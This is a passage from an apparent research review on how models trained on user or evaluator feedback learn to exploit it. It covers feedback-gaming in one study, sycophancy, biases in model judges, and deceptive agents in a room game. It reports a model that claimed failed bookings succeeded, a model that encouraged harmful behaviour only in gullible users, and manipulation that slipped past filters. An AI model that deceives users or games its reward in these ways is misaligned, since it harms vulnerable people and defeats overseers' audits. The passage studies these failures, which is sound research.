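The programming result depends on an artificial reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of code to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule imitated the evaluators well, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with their judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The programs' actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the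 evaluators' judgements.

In the question-answering task, the test used different people from those whose judgements shaped the reward. The model had learned to exploit mistakes common enough to reappear in a new group, as one would expect if averaging removes individual quirks but not shared errors.

These evaluators had little time and may not have known how training had shaped the answers. People who knew that a model had learned to sound convincing might have discounted its arguments more, but the experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest give little reason to expect that they would have discounted them enough.

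### A few easily influenced users

Professional raters can receive instructions and training. Ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually receive neither, and some may be much easier to please than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users.

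In one setting, the user asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This is deceptive inflation of the kind Lang and colleagues describe, and any user would be exposed to it because the error was hidden.

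In another setting, users discussed problems such as substance abuse. Some gave positive feedback when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, while others preferred sound advice. The model's input included background information suggesting whether a user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

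The market with some credulous investors works differently because the analyst sends everyone the same message. With a bias of $5 and 2 percent of investors credulous, the analyst would inflate the message by *b*/α, or $250. Each credulous investor would be wrong by that amount, and the average error across all investors would be $5.

Suppose the analyst can recognise the credulous investors and write to them separately. The analyst would add only $5 in its message to them, because it no longer needs them to raise the average valuation. Each credulous investor would be wrong by $5, and the average error over all investors would be 10 cents. In this model, targeting makes the lies smaller and reduces the total error.

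Williams and colleagues' system resembles the second analyst, because it earned its reward from one user at a time. We can't use the comparison to judge how serious the harm is, since $5 of bias has no equivalent in a conversation about drugs. But it does show that the effect of a few credulous receivers depends on whether everyone gets the same message. If everyone does, those few can lead the sender to distort it for all of them, though anyone who knows the truth can spot the exaggeration. Tailored messages leave most users safe but make the distortion harder to find. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a user from the vulnerable 2 percent.

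The experiment probably made targeting easier than it would be in practice. The researchers used language models to simulate the users and had another model add hints about each user's character to the background information. Real users reveal their character less clearly, although a long conversation or a stored history could contain similar hints.

### Do users reward flattery?

Flattery benefits an AI only if real users reward it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their views to a correct one. Models trained to predict human preferences also sometimes scored such answers higher. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments about conflicts with other people, with 1,604 participants.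 Participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

Rating an answer higher because it agrees with the user isn't always a mistake, since the user is sometimes right. But in the conflict experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see flattering answers, so on average they had no better case than the others. Their greater confidence is therefore a sign of error, even if nobody can tell which of them were wrong.

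OpenAI's account of its April 2025 ChatGPT update suggests that something similar happened in a real product. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later concluded that the added signal from users' ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

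The update combined several changes, so it's unclear from this case how much users' ratings contributed. Users and expert testers disagreed before the release, possibly because users who liked individual answers missed a pattern that the testers noticed in the model's behaviour as a whole. If so, more ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident without correcting the error.

### Language models as receivers

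Developers also use language models as judges, partly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on such judges. Strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, but they tended to favour longer answers and their own writing, and sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed.

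High agreement with people is only partly reassuring, because a judge that copied every human error would agree with people perfectly. The judges' biases differ in how easily a sender can exploit them. A developer can counter a bias towards answers in a certain position by randomising their order, but if a judge prefers long answers, training can make answers longer. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

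Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for rational receivers. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, did so in simulated debates, citing evidence that such models approximate Bayesian updating. As a check, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations in which a small Llama model was the receiver, and they generally judged that its opinions moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This test is much weaker than comparing the model's beliefs with a known correct answer, as researchers can do in a game with numbers. People who correct too little for a sender's bias might also find it reasonable when a model does the same.

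Casey and colleagues' experiment does have a known correct answer, and the models in it were often too distrustful. Four AI agents, each running on a different model, had to choose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, worth 2 points to an agent that was alone there and less to agents that shared. The fourth, called the death room, cost an agent 1 point. One agent knew which room was the death room, and the others didn't know that any agent had this information.

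The informed agent behaved honestly in 79 of the 392 games, usually by naming the death room or hinting at it. About half of the agents who received such a warning questioned it. Of those who did, 44 percent entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of those who didn't. Roughly a third of all warned agents therefore entered it, whereas only a quarter would have if they had chosen a room at random.

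The doubters' scepticism was partly reasonable, because an agent that wants a food room to itself has a reason to call it dangerous, and nobody had told the others that a player might know the truth. But informed agents almost never lied outright about a room. They usually deceived others by staying silent or suggesting that someone else take the death room. A receiver familiar with these senders would have believed a warning and distrusted a friendly suggestion. The researchers didn't control which agents became sceptical, so the link between doubt and bad choices may also have other causes.

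In games where the informed agent was honest, at least one other agent entered the death room 88 percent of the time. That fell to 0.4 percent when the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the room's location. One condition for unraveling is that the receiver knows the sender has the information, and here that knowledge seems to have led receivers to heed warnings instead of arguing with them.

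The wording of a warning may matter too. In a separate set of games, Casey and colleagues made two more honest versions of one model, the first by adjusting its internal activity as it ran and the second by giving it extra training. Both versions were honest in more than 90 percent of games and typically gave the same kind of receiver three warnings per game. The first version wrote longer warnings, which 4 percent of receivers questioned, and no receiver entered the death room. The second wrote one-line warnings, which 37 percent questioned, and at least one receiver entered the death room in 22 percent of games.
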